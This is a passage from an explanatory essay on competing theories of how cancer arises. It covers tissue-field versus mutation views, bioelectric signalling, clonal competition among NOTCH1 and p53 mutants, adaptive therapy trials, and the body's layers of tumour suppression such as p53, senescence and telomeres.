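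Other experiments also gave different results. In 1988 Miyamoto and colleagues got tumours after treating mammary cells with NMU in a dish and putting them into untreated stroma. Maffini and colleagues reply that this group used about ten times as many cells, may have transferred treated fibroblasts along with them, and operated just before the transplant, so the stroma was still healing. In mice given a different carcinogen, treating the stroma alone did not speed up tumours, but treating precancerous epithelial cells did. These experiments show that damaged surroundings can decide whether a tumour forms in some systems, but not that they do so in general.

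### Cancers without known drivers

Huang and colleagues argue that DNA sequencing has exposed weaknesses in the mutation theory, which researchers expected it to confirm. Some ependymomas, which are tumours of the brain and spinal cord, look and behave alike but have few or no mutations in common. Normal tissue often contains many driver mutations, as do some early growths that rarely become cancers. Only about 1% of cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, progress to cancer.

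Rhabdomyosarcoma, the essay's other example of a cancer without consistent drivers, is a weaker example because one of the main types of this muscle-like tumour usually carries a characteristic fusion of two genes. The childhood ependymomas also share an abnormal pattern of chemical marks on their DNA. A clone could spread because of such inherited marks, without any mutation.

To explain cancers of this kind, Huang and colleagues treat a cell type as a stable pattern of gene activity. A toy example shows how one set of genes can have several stable patterns. Suppose two genes each suppress the other, with activities *x* and *y* that change at the rates

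*a* / (1 + *y*²) − *x* for the first gene, and *a* / (1 + *x*²) − *y* for the second,

where *a* is the highest rate at which either gene can make its product. If *a* is 3, the cell settles with *x* at about 2.62 and *y* at about 0.38, or the other way round. After a small disturbance it returns to the same pattern, and its daughters can inherit that pattern. A large disturbance can move it permanently to the other one, although no gene has changed.

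If a mutation lowers *a* to 2.2, the two patterns move closer together, at about 1.56 and 0.64, so a smaller disturbance can switch the cell between them. If *a* falls below 2, only one stable pattern remains.

A human cell has thousands of interacting genes. Huang and colleagues think that this network has many stable patterns of activity that healthy cells never enter, and that some of these are cancers. Stress, inflammation or damaged surroundings could push a cell into one, and a mutation could make the move easier. Giving mutations even this role is a concession, since Sonnenschein and Soto had described them in 2020 as irrelevant by-products. The idea is hard to test until someone can say in advance which patterns are cancerous.

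### The reply from the mutation side, and positions in between

The biologist David Vaux defended the mutation theory in 2011 with the example of chronic myeloid leukaemia. In this disease, two chromosomes swap pieces and create a fused gene whose product makes the cells divide. The drug imatinib blocks that product and controls the disease in most patients. When the leukaemia returns, its cells often have a new mutation in the fused gene that stops the drug from working. Huang and colleagues accept that this kind of resistance probably arises by simple Darwinian evolution.

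Inherited cancers are another difficulty for the tissue theory. Sonnenschein and Soto explain them by noting that every cell in the tissue carries the inherited mutation, so the whole field is abnormal. That could explain why people with one working copy of a tumour suppressor gene are prone to cancer, but not why the tumour's cells have so often lost that copy while their neighbours still have it, a pattern the mutation theory predicts.

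Bertolaso and Dieli (2017) take a position between the two camps in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*. They propose that the tissue field allows or prevents selection on mutations. A driver mutation may give a cell no advantage in orderly tissue but let it outgrow its neighbours in disordered tissue. They think selection explains how cells survive during metastasis better than it explains how a cancer starts.

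In their 2024 review, Laplane and Maley start from clonal evolution and move towards a middle position. They keep clonal evolution as the framework but extend it to include changes that cells inherit without mutation and the effect of a clone's surroundings on how well it does. They do not claim that clonal evolution explains everything about cancer.

These middle positions fit the evidence best. The rat experiment is hard to explain if only the epithelial cell matters, and the leukaemia is hard to explain if mutations are by-products. But a theory with both causes rules out fewer possible results, so to be testable it has to predict which tissue changes will let a given mutation spread.

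### Levin's account of cells that lose contact

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts, also places the fault in the relation between a cell and the body, but emphasises electrical signals. Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, normally with the inside negative. Many cells are also joined by gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between them. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin argues that these channels are special because a calcium pulse that arrives through one carries no mark of where it began, so the receiving cell responds as if the pulse were its own.

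On this account, such signals bind cells into networks that build and repair large structures. A salamander's cells, for example, regrow a lost leg and then stop. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin argues that cancer occurs when a cell loses its connection to the network and behaves like its single-celled ancestors, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions suit it. Some proposals for AI systems draw on this idea.

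Levin's group tests it in embryos and tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus*. To see how the researchers change a cell's voltage, consider the voltage at which one kind of positive ion stops flowing overall:

*E* = 58 mV × log₁₀(concentration outside / concentration inside),

at about 20 °C, with the sign reversed for negative ions such as chloride. Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, list potassium concentrations of 0.2 millimolar outside the frog cells and 51 inside, which gives about −140 mV. Opening more potassium channels therefore makes the inside of the cell more negative, or hyperpolarises it. The opposite change is depolarisation.

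**Causing abnormal growth.** Some experiments caused abnormal growth by changing cells' voltage, without using a carcinogen or a cancer gene. *Beyond Neurons* describes how depolarising one group of cells made genetically normal pigment cells multiply and invade blood vessels and the brain. Depolarising cells in the head was enough to change pigment cells in the tail. Serotonin, a chemical messenger, carries the signal. In a 2025 study, *Universal multilayer network embedding reveals a causal link between GABA neurotransmitter and cancer*, the drug muscimol had a similar effect on tadpoles.

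The altered pigment cells resemble melanoma in shape and in how they spread, but pigment cells also migrate in normal development. The experiments show that a signal from elsewhere can start invasive behaviour in cells with normal DNA, but not that the cells have become a cancer that would continue without the signal.

**Preventing tumour-like growths.** Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, injected frog embryos with messenger RNA for cancer-promoting proteins. Up to half of the embryos developed growths with several features of tumours, including rapid division and low oxygen. In some embryos, the researchers also put a potassium channel into a different cell at the 16-cell stage, which hyperpolarised that cell's descendants, far from the growth site. This cut the share of embryos with growths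 by roughly 30–40%, depending on the cancer gene, so a share of one half would fall to about a third. Embryos without growths still contained the cancer-promoting protein.

Chernet and Levin also found a likely mechanism. Voltage appears to affect how cells move butyrate, a small molecule that gut bacteria make. Butyrate can slow cell division by blocking an enzyme involved in packaging DNA. Antibiotics interfered with the effect, which suggests that the frogs' own bacteria supply the butyrate.

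Chernet and colleagues used channels and pumps that respond to light. Switching them on early, in the same cells that carried mutant *KRAS* messenger RNA, reduced the share of embryos with growths by 31–32%. When the team waited until growths had formed before switching them on, the share of tadpoles that lost their growths was 31% higher with treatment than without. Three cancer drugs did not have this effect in the same test.

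This is weaker evidence about human tumours than it may seem. Cells eventually break down injected messenger RNA, whereas a mutation in DNA persists. Some untreated growths also disappeared. One of the light-activated channels hyperpolarises frog cells only because fresh water contains so little sodium, and it depolarises mammalian neurons.

Work by other groups supports a link between voltage and cancer, though causation does not always run in the direction Levin proposes. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?*, screened 358 records and included 26 studies. Cancer cells were consistently depolarised. For example, liver cancer stem cells averaged −7 mV, against −23 mV for healthy comparison cells. But healthy cells also depolarise when they prepare to divide, so part of the difference may result from fast growth. Desoyer and colleagues conclude that depolarisation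 is a consequence of cancer signalling and, in some settings, also a cause.

### Experiments on voltage and the language of goals

Levin describes cells and tissues as having goals, and cancer as a shrinking of the cell's "self". The words can have a modest meaning. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it detects a difference from a set temperature and acts to reduce it. A regrowing leg may work similarly, since growth stops when the leg is complete.

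*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) derives three predictions from this account: it should be possible to detect early cancers by their electrical state, induce cancer-like behaviour in genetically normal cells, and normalise tumours despite their genetic defects. The frog experiments give some support to each. But anyone who thinks voltage affects cell division would make the same predictions. The butyrate mechanism needs only channels, a molecule and an enzyme, none of which contains a description of the finished animal.

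To test whether a network of cells pursues a goal, researchers could disturb a tissue in several ways and check whether its cells take different routes to the same final shape. They could then cut the cells' connections and test whether that ability disappears before the cells start to multiply. The tumour experiments did not measure this, but they support the claim that distant cells help to restrain growth, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what the network does.

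### Repairing the surroundings

Removing or killing mutated cells is the obvious treatment if cancer is purely a disease of those cells, but if the surrounding tissue restrains them, doctors can also try to restore that restraint. Killing cells can also make the cancer worse. In pancreatic cancer, treatments aimed at fibroblasts that researchers thought were helping the tumour led to more invasion, apparently because some of those fibroblasts had been restraining the tumour.

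Doctors already treat acute promyelocytic leukaemia with a relative of vitamin A that makes immature cells mature instead of killing them directly. Supporters of both views can claim this success, because the drug restores normal development by acting on the product of a mutation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treatments of this type have had limited success so far.

Repairing the tissue also leaves the altered cells in place. A tumour cell that behaves normally among healthy neighbours still has its mutations, and it may start growing again if injury, inflammation or age disturbs the tissue. The repair therefore has to last as long as those cells and their descendants do, whereas surgery can be a single event.

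## Does competition among cells cause cancer or hold it back?

A cell that outgrows its neighbours does not necessarily become a cancer. Newer methods have revealed enormous numbers of clones with cancer-linked mutations in healthy people, most of them too small for ordinary DNA sequencing to detect. Experiments in mice suggest that some of these clones even protect against tumours.

### Driver mutations in healthy tissue

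Standard sequencing of a mixed sample of cells can detect a mutation only if more than about 1–5% of the DNA copies carry it, because rarer mutations can't be distinguished from sequencing errors. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) used NanoSeq, which reads both strands of each DNA molecule. A real mutation appears on both strands, while most errors appear on only one. NanoSeq makes fewer than five errors per billion DNA letters, and a normal adult cell has around 100 mutations per billion, so a single molecule is enough to identify a mutation.

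Lawson and colleagues sequenced 239 genes in cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers aged 21 to 91, and in 371 blood samples from the same group. To find drivers, the mutations that help cells multiply, they compared mutations that change a protein with silent ones. Silent mutations rarely affect a cell's growth, so they show how many protein-changing mutations to expect by chance. The genes under selection in the cheek had more than 90,000 protein-changing mutations, and the team estimates that about 62,000 of these were drivers. Their test identified 49 genes under selection, but in three the signal came from traces of blood in the swabs, so the published count for the cheek lining is 46.

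Nearly all the clones were tiny. The team found 95.5% of the mutations in only one molecule each, and about 90% were in fewer than one in a thousand DNA copies. Even so, 10–20% of older people's cheek cells carried a driver mutation. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Improved genetic tool reveals hidden mutations that can drive cancer* (2025), most mutant clones did not keep growing over time.

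Mutant clones take over more of the lining in some organs than in others. In the bladder, *Sex and smoking bias in the selection of somatic mutations* (2025) reports many driver mutations, but in most cases the mutant clones covered less than 1% of the lining. Mutant clones can cover much more of the oesophagus. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Testa, Castelli and Pelosi, 2023) describes a study of non-cancerous tissue from nine organ donors. Cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* covered 1–6% of the lining in the three donors under 40, and 30–80% in five of the six older donors.

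Driver mutations are therefore far more common than tumours, but some are more dangerous than others. Lawson and colleagues compared healthy cheek cells with squamous cancers of the head and neck.

| Gene | Cheek cells with a driver mutation, ages 65–85 | Cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| *NOTCH1* | about 10% | 16% |
| *TP53* | about 3% | 69% |

If these cancers arose from cheek cells at random, about 3% of them would have a *TP53* mutation. But the odds of finding one are about 70 times as high in the cancers as in the healthy cells, while the odds of finding a *NOTCH1* mutation are less than twice as high. The figure of 70 doesn't measure how much a *TP53* mutation raises the risk of cancer, because some tumours may acquire the mutation after they have started to grow, and the cancer patients may have smoked more than the volunteers. The contrast between the genes is still large.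 Lawson and colleagues conclude that a cell with a *NOTCH1* mutation is about as likely to become cancerous as a cell without one.

Mutations in *CDKN2A* and *PTEN* showed the reverse pattern. They are common in head and neck cancers but gave cells little or no advantage in the healthy cheek. Whether a mutation counts as a driver therefore depends on the stage at which it occurs. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck between mutant but normal-looking tissue and cancer, where cells begin to gain and lose large pieces of chromosome.

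### How *NOTCH1* mutants take over the oesophagus

The lining of the oesophagus is a stack of cell layers, and only cells in the bottom layer divide. Each division produces two cells that can divide again, two that mature, or one of each. Maturing cells leave the bottom layer, move up and eventually fall off the surface. In healthy tissue the first two outcomes are equally common, and a cell divides when a neighbour leaves, so the layer doesn't become too full.

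NOTCH1 is a receptor that helps regulate this process. When a signal protein binds to it, part of the receptor breaks off, enters the nucleus and changes which genes are active. In *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) deleted one or both copies of the receptor's gene in scattered cells of the mouse oesophagus, marked these cells with a fluorescent protein and followed their descendants.

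More of the mutant cells' daughters stayed in the bottom layer and kept the ability to divide, though the mutant cells did not divide faster than normal ones. Clones that had lost both copies also made the normal cells at their edges mature and leave the layer sooner than usual, which made room for more mutant cells. Cells that had lost one copy outcompeted normal cells, and cells that then lost the second copy outcompeted both. Abby and colleagues found the result of this two-step process in people. Of 86 small samples from six donors aged 43 to 78, 70 had *NOTCH1* mutations, and in 51 of those 70 both copies were probably altered.

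Once mutant cells had filled the mouse oesophagus, their divisions returned to balance. A year later the lining's thickness, cell density and share of dividing cells were all normal. A 2015 commentary, *Cell competition*, describes mice in which cells with Notch signalling blocked in a different way had replaced the whole lining. More than a year later these mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours, although the bottom layer of the lining was about 30% more crowded than usual.

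Abby and colleagues then gave mice a mutagen, a chemical that causes mutations, together with a drug that helps tumours form in this type of experiment. Mice whose lining lacked *Notch1* developed about as many tumours as normal mice, but the tumours were smaller and contained fewer dividing cells. The team also let tumours develop for nine weeks in mice with working *Notch1*, then gave the mice an antibody that blocks NOTCH1. Six weeks later, their tumours were smaller than those of untreated mice.

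Loss of *Notch1* therefore helps a clone spread through healthy tissue but slows its growth as a tumour. This result applies to the oesophagus but not to every organ. In one type of leukaemia, the typical *NOTCH1* mutations promote the disease by making the receptor overactive.

Mutants can also stop spreading before they fill a tissue. Cells with one mutant copy of the *p53* gene spread quickly through mouse skin at first, then slowed, and covered about 30% of the bottom layer after 15 months. In *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion*, Kostiou, Hall and colleagues (2021) tried several rules for how crowding affects cells. The *p53* mutants' spread fitted a rule under which crowded mutant cells produce fewer dividing daughters. The complete takeover by Notch mutants fitted a rule under which crowding makes both mutant and normal cells more likely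 to mature. If the simulations are right, both mutants break the rule that balances division against maturation but still follow a rule about crowding.

### Mutant clones that remove tumours

Competing clones can also affect tumours that form among them. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, gave mice a mutagen found in tobacco smoke and tracked the microscopic, premalignant tumours that followed, most of which soon disappeared. Testa and colleagues report 588 tumours ten days after treatment and 42 after 18 months, although the survivors had grown to about 40 times their earlier size. The tumour cells were not dying or dividing abnormally, and the immune system was not removing them.

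The tumours could have disappeared by chance, since even a clone with a growth advantage often dies out while it is small. Colom and colleagues' model of this process matched the fall in tumour numbers, so they needed experiments in which chance and competition would produce different results.

In one experiment, Colom and colleagues waited until after the mutagen treatment to create clones with blocked Notch signalling, which spread rapidly. If such clones remove every tumour they reach, the share of tumours lost should equal the share of the lining they cover. For example, if they cover 60% of the lining and the rest has five tumours per square millimetre, the whole lining should average two per square millimetre, a loss of 60%. If tumours disappear only by chance, the clones should make no difference. The researchers found that the loss rose with the area covered, while tumour density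 outside the clones did not change.

Another experiment used a drug that blocks Notch signalling in all cells. This removes the Notch mutants' advantage by making every other cell behave like the mutants. Mice that received the drug between 10 and 24 days after the mutagen kept more tumours than untreated mice.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that neighbouring clones eliminate early tumours in mice, but the evidence in people is only suggestive. Testa and colleagues describe a screening programme in the Chinese region of Feicheng that followed 1,753 people with dysplasia, an abnormal growth that can precede oesophageal cancer. After a median of 2.3 years, the dysplasia had regressed in 62.2% of them and progressed in 8.2%. Competition could cause such regression, but so could healing, and a later biopsy could have missed the abnormal patch.

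Blocking Notch signalling saved tumours in the drug experiment but slowed them in Abby and colleagues' antibody experiment, and timing can explain the difference. The drug acted early, protecting tiny tumours from stronger neighbours, while the antibody was given later and reduced the growth of tumours that had already survived. Abby and colleagues suggest that blocking NOTCH1 might help prevent cancer of the oesophagus, but a drug given too early could allow more tumours to survive.

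Competition also changes which tumours remain. Suppose that at the start a share *R* of the tumours can resist displacement and the rest cannot, and that competition leaves a fraction *p* of the vulnerable ones. Resistant tumours then make up

*R* / (*R* + (1 − *R*) × *p*)

of the survivors. With *R* at 5% and *p* at 10%, their share rises to about 34% without any new mutation. Colom and colleagues found a shift of this kind. *Notch1* mutations, and mutations in another gene, *Atp2a2*, were more common in one-year-old tumours than in ten-day-old ones. The process that removes most early tumours leaves behind the ones that are hardest to displace.

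Mutant neighbours can restrain dangerous clones as well as visible tumours. In *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* (2022), cells with one mutant copy of *p53* took over most of the oesophagus within a year in mice that had received no mutagen. In mice whose oesophageal lining was already full of other mutants, the *p53*-mutant cells covered only 5.5% of it.

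Changes in the tissue can remove this restraint. Testa and colleagues describe an experiment in which low doses of radiation stopped normal cells in the mouse oesophagus from dividing but did not affect *p53* mutants, so the mutants spread. When the mice also received an antioxidant, normal cells multiplied again and the mutants declined. The same mutation could therefore help or hinder a clone's spread, depending on what else the cells were exposed to.

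### Winners and losers in fruit flies

Biologists discovered cell competition in 1975 in the larval tissue that becomes a fruit fly's wings. Cong and Cagan (2024), in *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals*, review the research since then. The original experiments used cells that had lost one of their two copies of a gene for ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. A fly made entirely of such cells can live, but the cells die when they are next to normal ones. Biologists call the cells that disappear losers and those that replace them winners. Whether a cell wins depends on its neighbours, so a winner in one tissue can be a loser in another.

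Some potential tumour cells lose the competition with their neighbours. The gene *scribble* helps cells in a sheet keep a distinct top and bottom. When all the cells in a tissue lack it, they multiply too much, but mutant cells surrounded by normal ones are eliminated. Contact with a normal cell triggers the elimination, because a protein called Sas on the normal cell binds to a receptor on the mutant and weakens a growth signal inside it. If the normal neighbours lack Sas, the mutants overgrow.

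Another mechanism uses Flower, a membrane protein that comes in several forms. Cells that make its "Lose" forms undergo apoptosis when they touch cells that make a winning form. In both mechanisms, the outcome depends on differences between cells that touch, and no cell has to detect a tumour as such.

Further changes can turn a loser into a winner.

- **A second mutation.** Cells that lack *scribble* and also have an overactive form of the protein Ras grow into invasive tumours.
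- **The body's metabolism.** High insulin levels raise protein production in cells that lack *scribble* and let them overgrow. The diabetes drug metformin suppressed these tumours in flies.
- **Another mutant clone.** A benign growth with overactive Ras can become invasive when it lies next to cells that lack *scribble*, even if no single cell has both changes.

Competition can also help a tumour from the start. Fly cells that make extra Myc, a protein that increases protein production, outcompete and kill normal cells. They lose this advantage if they also have a slight ribosome defect.

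Cong and Cagan find that competition among cells can both hold back and promote cancer in mammals. In the mouse pancreas, cells with a mutant *KRAS* gene carry more of a surface receptor called EPHA2, and normal cells push these mutant cells out. Without the receptor, the mutant cells stay and form early growths. But intestinal tumours with mutations in three major cancer genes grew more when they interacted with normal intestinal cells. Competition has no fixed effect on cancer because it favours whichever cells do best at that place and time, which may be healthy cells, harmless mutants or tumour cells.

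### Adaptive therapy

Some doctors have tried to treat cancer by using the competition between cells inside a tumour. Standard cancer therapy gives the highest dose a patient can tolerate. If a few cells resist the drug, that dose kills their competitors and gives the resistant cells room to grow, which ecologists call competitive release. Adaptive therapy stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. It relies on resistance having a drawback, such as the energy a cell uses to pump the drug out. Sensitive cells should then outcompete resistant ones once the drug is stopped.

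Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe this with a standard equation from ecology. If a tumour has *S* sensitive and *R* resistant cells and room for *K* cells in all, the resistant population grows at a rate proportional to

*R* × (1 − (*R* + *a* × *S*) / *K*),

where *a* is the effect of one sensitive cell on the growth of resistant cells, compared with the effect of one more resistant cell. When resistant cells are rare, they decline if *S* is greater than *K* / *a*. The table gives that threshold for a tumour with room for 10,000 cells.

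| Value of *a* | Sensitive cells needed to make resistant ones decline |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12,500, more than the tumour can hold |
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 6 | about 1,700 |

In the model, continuous treatment leaves room for only 1,000 sensitive cells, which is below all three thresholds, so resistant cells grow. Stopping the drug early keeps the sensitive population large enough to suppress the resistant cells if *a* is high enough.

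The team tested the idea at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. The men took abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of testosterone, which most of these cancer cells need. Doctors estimated the size of the cancer from the blood level of PSA, a protein that prostate cells make. They stopped abiraterone when PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

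| | Adaptive dosing | Continuous dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients without progression at the time of the report | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive dosing spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. These differences are large, but the trial was not randomised. The team found the comparison patients by searching medical records for men who met the trial's entry criteria but had chosen standard treatment. Men who joined the trial may have differed in other ways, and doctors checked their PSA more often. Mistry criticised the analysis and reporting of the trial's earlier results, and the team published a reply, *Response to Mistry*, in 2021.

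The evidence that competition caused the benefit is weaker than the evidence of the benefit itself. Zhang and colleagues inferred the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells from PSA rather than counting them, assuming that all the cancer cells make about the same amount of it. Before the trial they had set *a* at about 2. Fitting the model to the patients' results gave about 6, and simulations with that value suggested that good timing could nearly eliminate the resistant cells. They also suggested that most patients whose cancer progressed had stayed on the drug too long, because scans and appointments delayed the decision to stop. These explanations rely on the same data used to fit the model, so only new patients can test them.

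Pauses in treatment are not enough by themselves. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025) reviews older trials that gave hormone treatment with breaks on a fixed schedule and found little or no difference in outcomes. Zhang and colleagues reply that patients in one of these trials first received eight months of continuous treatment, which would have killed most of the sensitive cells. This explanation is reasonable. If it is right, breaks should help when they begin early but not when they begin late, and a randomised trial could compare the two.

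More recent results are mixed. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, found that adaptive dosing with the chemotherapy drug carboplatin worked better without a higher daily dose, because the resistant cells were less fit. They also found that fragments of tumour DNA in the blood can track the resistant population, which could guide dosing in future clinical trials. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) identifies the effect of crowding on growth and the tumour's capacity to evolve as limits on the therapy in a mouse model. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (2025) considers whether changes in cell behaviour without mutation could undermine the method, since it depends on resistance making cells less fit.

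For breast cancer, *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) still bases the expected benefit of adaptive therapy on mathematical models and preclinical studies. It is also unclear why adaptive therapy works. Robert Gatenby, who helped develop it, co-wrote the 2026 paper by Thomas and colleagues that attributes its success to disruption of the tumour's organisation.

### Broken growth rules and the rival views

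Breaking a growth rule is not enough to cause cancer, and it does not always harm the body. This complicates the cheating view, because *NOTCH1* mutants in the oesophagus are the clearest cheats in healthy tissue, yet they do little damage and can remove early tumours. They fit the view's definition of a cheat very well because they upset the balance between dividing and maturing cells and spread by displacing their neighbours. They gain only while less competitive cells surround them and behave almost normally among their own kind, so "cheat" correctly describes why they spread.

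Defenders of the view can answer that cancer requires several kinds of cheating together. *NOTCH1* mutant cells produce too many dividing daughters, but they still mature, stay in their tissue and maintain its structure. This agrees with Aktipis and colleagues' suggestion that a cancer may need both demographic and economic cheating. But if so, cheating alone no longer predicts danger. Defenders must also explain which broken rules matter, and the figures for *TP53* and *NOTCH1* show how much the danger can vary from one broken rule to another.

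Gardner's argument fits the evidence better. If selection among cells and selection among animals are separate processes, they need not oppose each other, and with *NOTCH1* they apparently do not. A clone can spread for reasons unrelated to the body's survival and still lower the risk of a tumour.

The way these clones stop expanding gives some support to Germain's view. The mutants return to balance because they still respond to crowding and to their neighbours, through mechanisms that healthy cells already have. But selection has a larger role here than in his examples of single-step changes. It determines which clones fill the oesophagus and which tumours survive among them, even if it creates no new abilities.

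Soto and Sonnenschein can cite as evidence the large areas of mutant tissue that never become cancerous, and tumours whose fate depends on the cells around them. But their theory does not predict which neighbouring cells restrain tumours best. In Colom and colleagues' experiments, mutant clones did so, and the researchers changed the outcome by altering genes in the epithelium, not by repairing the stroma.

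## How the body's layers of suppression work, and how they fail together

Competing clones can remove a young tumour, but other defences repair, halt or kill most damaged cells before a tumour forms. Each of these defences is a suppression layer, one of several partly independent mechanisms that keep a cell or clone from becoming a cancer. *The real war on cancer* separates suppression inside the cell, which lowers the chance that a cancer ever starts, from policing by the immune system and surrounding tissue, which acts once cancer cells exist. Both have to be in place beforehand, because a patient can't evolve new defences against a tumour that can evolve within their lifetime.

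### DNA repair

The two strands of DNA pair up letter by letter, so damage or a copying error usually leaves a distortion or a mismatch. Repair enzymes bind to it, cut out the faulty stretch and rebuild it from the opposite strand. They have to finish before the cell next copies its DNA, because copying gives the wrong letter a matching partner and leaves the enzymes nothing to bind to.

DNA repair uses energy, delays division and can introduce new errors. When a cell joins two broken ends directly, for example, it may lose a few bases at the join.

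Tumours often lose a DNA repair gene. Nesse, in *Five Evolutionary Principles for Understanding Cancer*, considers these losses especially important because they greatly increase the variation that selection among cells can act on. People with xeroderma pigmentosum, who cannot properly repair DNA damage from sunlight, often develop skin cancer in childhood.

### Checkpoints

A cell commits to dividing when it passes the restriction point, shortly before it copies its DNA. It needs growth signals from outside to reach that point, but can finish dividing without them. *Expanding Roles of the E2F-RB-p53 Pathway in Tumor Suppression* (Zhou, Nakajima and colleagues, 2023) explains how a feedback loop produces this switch.

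1. Growth signals make the cell produce cyclin D, which activates the enzymes that free E2F from the retinoblastoma protein.
2. E2F switches on genes for division, including those for cyclin E and for more E2F.
3. Cyclin E activates another enzyme that frees still more E2F. The loop now runs without the growth signals.

Other checkpoints halt a cell whose DNA is damaged, or whose chromosomes have not all attached to the fibres that pull them apart.

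Stricter control of cell division would lower the risk of cancer, but Nesse points out that wounds would heal less well and organs such as the liver would be less able to replace lost cells. Tumours get past the restriction point in several ways. About 30% have mutations in *RB1*, the gene for the retinoblastoma protein. Others make too much cyclin D, or lose p16, a protein that inhibits the enzymes that cyclin D activates.

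### p53

Cells make p53 constantly, but a protein called MDM2 normally marks it for destruction within minutes. Two kinds of trouble let it accumulate.

- **Damaged DNA.** Damage activates enzymes that attach phosphate to p53, and MDM2 then binds to it less well.
- **Uncontrolled growth signals.** If the retinoblastoma protein fails, the freed E2F also switches on the gene for ARF, a protein that blocks MDM2.

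The ARF route makes p53 a backup for the restriction point. A cell that loses the retinoblastoma protein divides too readily, but the E2F that drives its division also raises its p53 level. Zhou and colleagues write that almost all cancers have therefore disabled both the retinoblastoma and p53 pathways.

p53 works by switching on other genes. One codes for p21, which halts division and gives the cell time for repairs. Others, including the genes for PUMA and NOXA, start apoptosis, in which enzymes called caspases take the cell apart. Kastenhuber and Lowe (2017), in *Putting p53 in context*, describe how timing can decide between these outcomes. A short pulse of p53 is enough to switch on the gene for p21, while at least one gene for apoptosis needs a sustained signal. Cells with brief, repairable damage may therefore pause, and cells with lasting damage may die. The type of cell and its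 surroundings also affect the result.

Too much p53 activity is harmful. *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism* describes mice that Tyner and colleagues engineered in 2002 to have overactive p53. More than 45% of the normal mice developed tumours, while the engineered mice were highly resistant. But the engineered mice lived for an average of 96 weeks, against 118 for the normal ones, and their muscles and bones wasted. *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* reports that mice with an extra copy of the *p53* gene under its normal controls resisted cancer and still lived a normal lifespan. Elephants have evolved many extra copies of the gene. The harm seems to come from p53 that is active when the cell doesn't need it.

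It is less clear which of p53's effects prevent tumours. Mice without p53 always develop them, usually lymphomas of the thymus. Kastenhuber and Lowe report that mice without p21, PUMA and NOXA, some of the main proteins through which p53 causes arrest and apoptosis, do not get these lymphomas. Other effects of p53 may matter more, or other proteins may compensate for the missing ones. *BCL-2 protein family* gives an example of such redundancy. Mice that lack only PUMA or only BIM, another protein that starts apoptosis, do not develop tumours spontaneously, but mice that lack both do in old age.

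The most direct way past this layer is a mutation in *TP53*, the gene for p53 and the most frequently mutated gene in human cancers. A tumour can also get past it by making too much MDM2 or losing ARF.

### Senescence

A senescent cell stays alive but stops dividing, usually for good. Damage, age or an overactive growth gene can cause senescence. Researchers discovered the growth gene's effect when they put an overactive *RAS* gene into normal human fibroblasts. As *Senescence in Cancer* recounts, the cells stopped dividing, and their levels of p53 and p16 rose. The excess growth signal disrupts DNA copying, and the resulting damage helps trigger the arrest.

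The standard example is an ordinary mole. According to *Cellular senescence and regulated cell death in cancer*, an overactive *BRAF* gene drives the mole's pigment cells into a state resembling senescence. The cells first multiply into a small patch and then stop, and most moles stay that way for decades.

Senescent cells can cause harm because they remain in the tissue and release signals. *Therapy-Induced Senescence in Cancer Treatment Resistance* explains that these signals sometimes attract immune cells, which remove the senescent cells. If the senescent cells persist, the same signals can stimulate the growth of new blood vessels and remodel the extracellular matrix, which may help other cells become cancerous.

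Cells get past senescence mainly by losing the proteins that enforce it. *Therapy-Induced Cellular Senescence* describes an experiment in which researchers inactivated PTEN, a tumour suppressor, in prostate cells, and the cells became senescent. When the researchers inactivated PTEN and p53 together, invasive cancer followed.

### Telomeres

Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. Most body cells cannot copy the very end of a chromosome, so their telomeres shorten each time they divide. Eventually the bare end resembles broken DNA, which activates p53 and makes the cell senescent. Human fibroblasts in a dish typically reach this limit after about 50 doublings.

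Fifty doublings would in principle turn one cell into about 10^15 cells, far more than a body contains. The limit therefore does little to stop a clone whose cells all survive, but it works much better against one that loses nearly as many cells as it makes. In the earlier example, where each cell divides with a probability of 0.51, the expected number of dividing cells after 50 rounds is 1.02^50, or about 2.7.

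Shorter telomeres would strengthen this defence, but Nesse notes that they would also speed ageing. Most cancers get around the limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres, often through a mutation near its gene, *TERT*.

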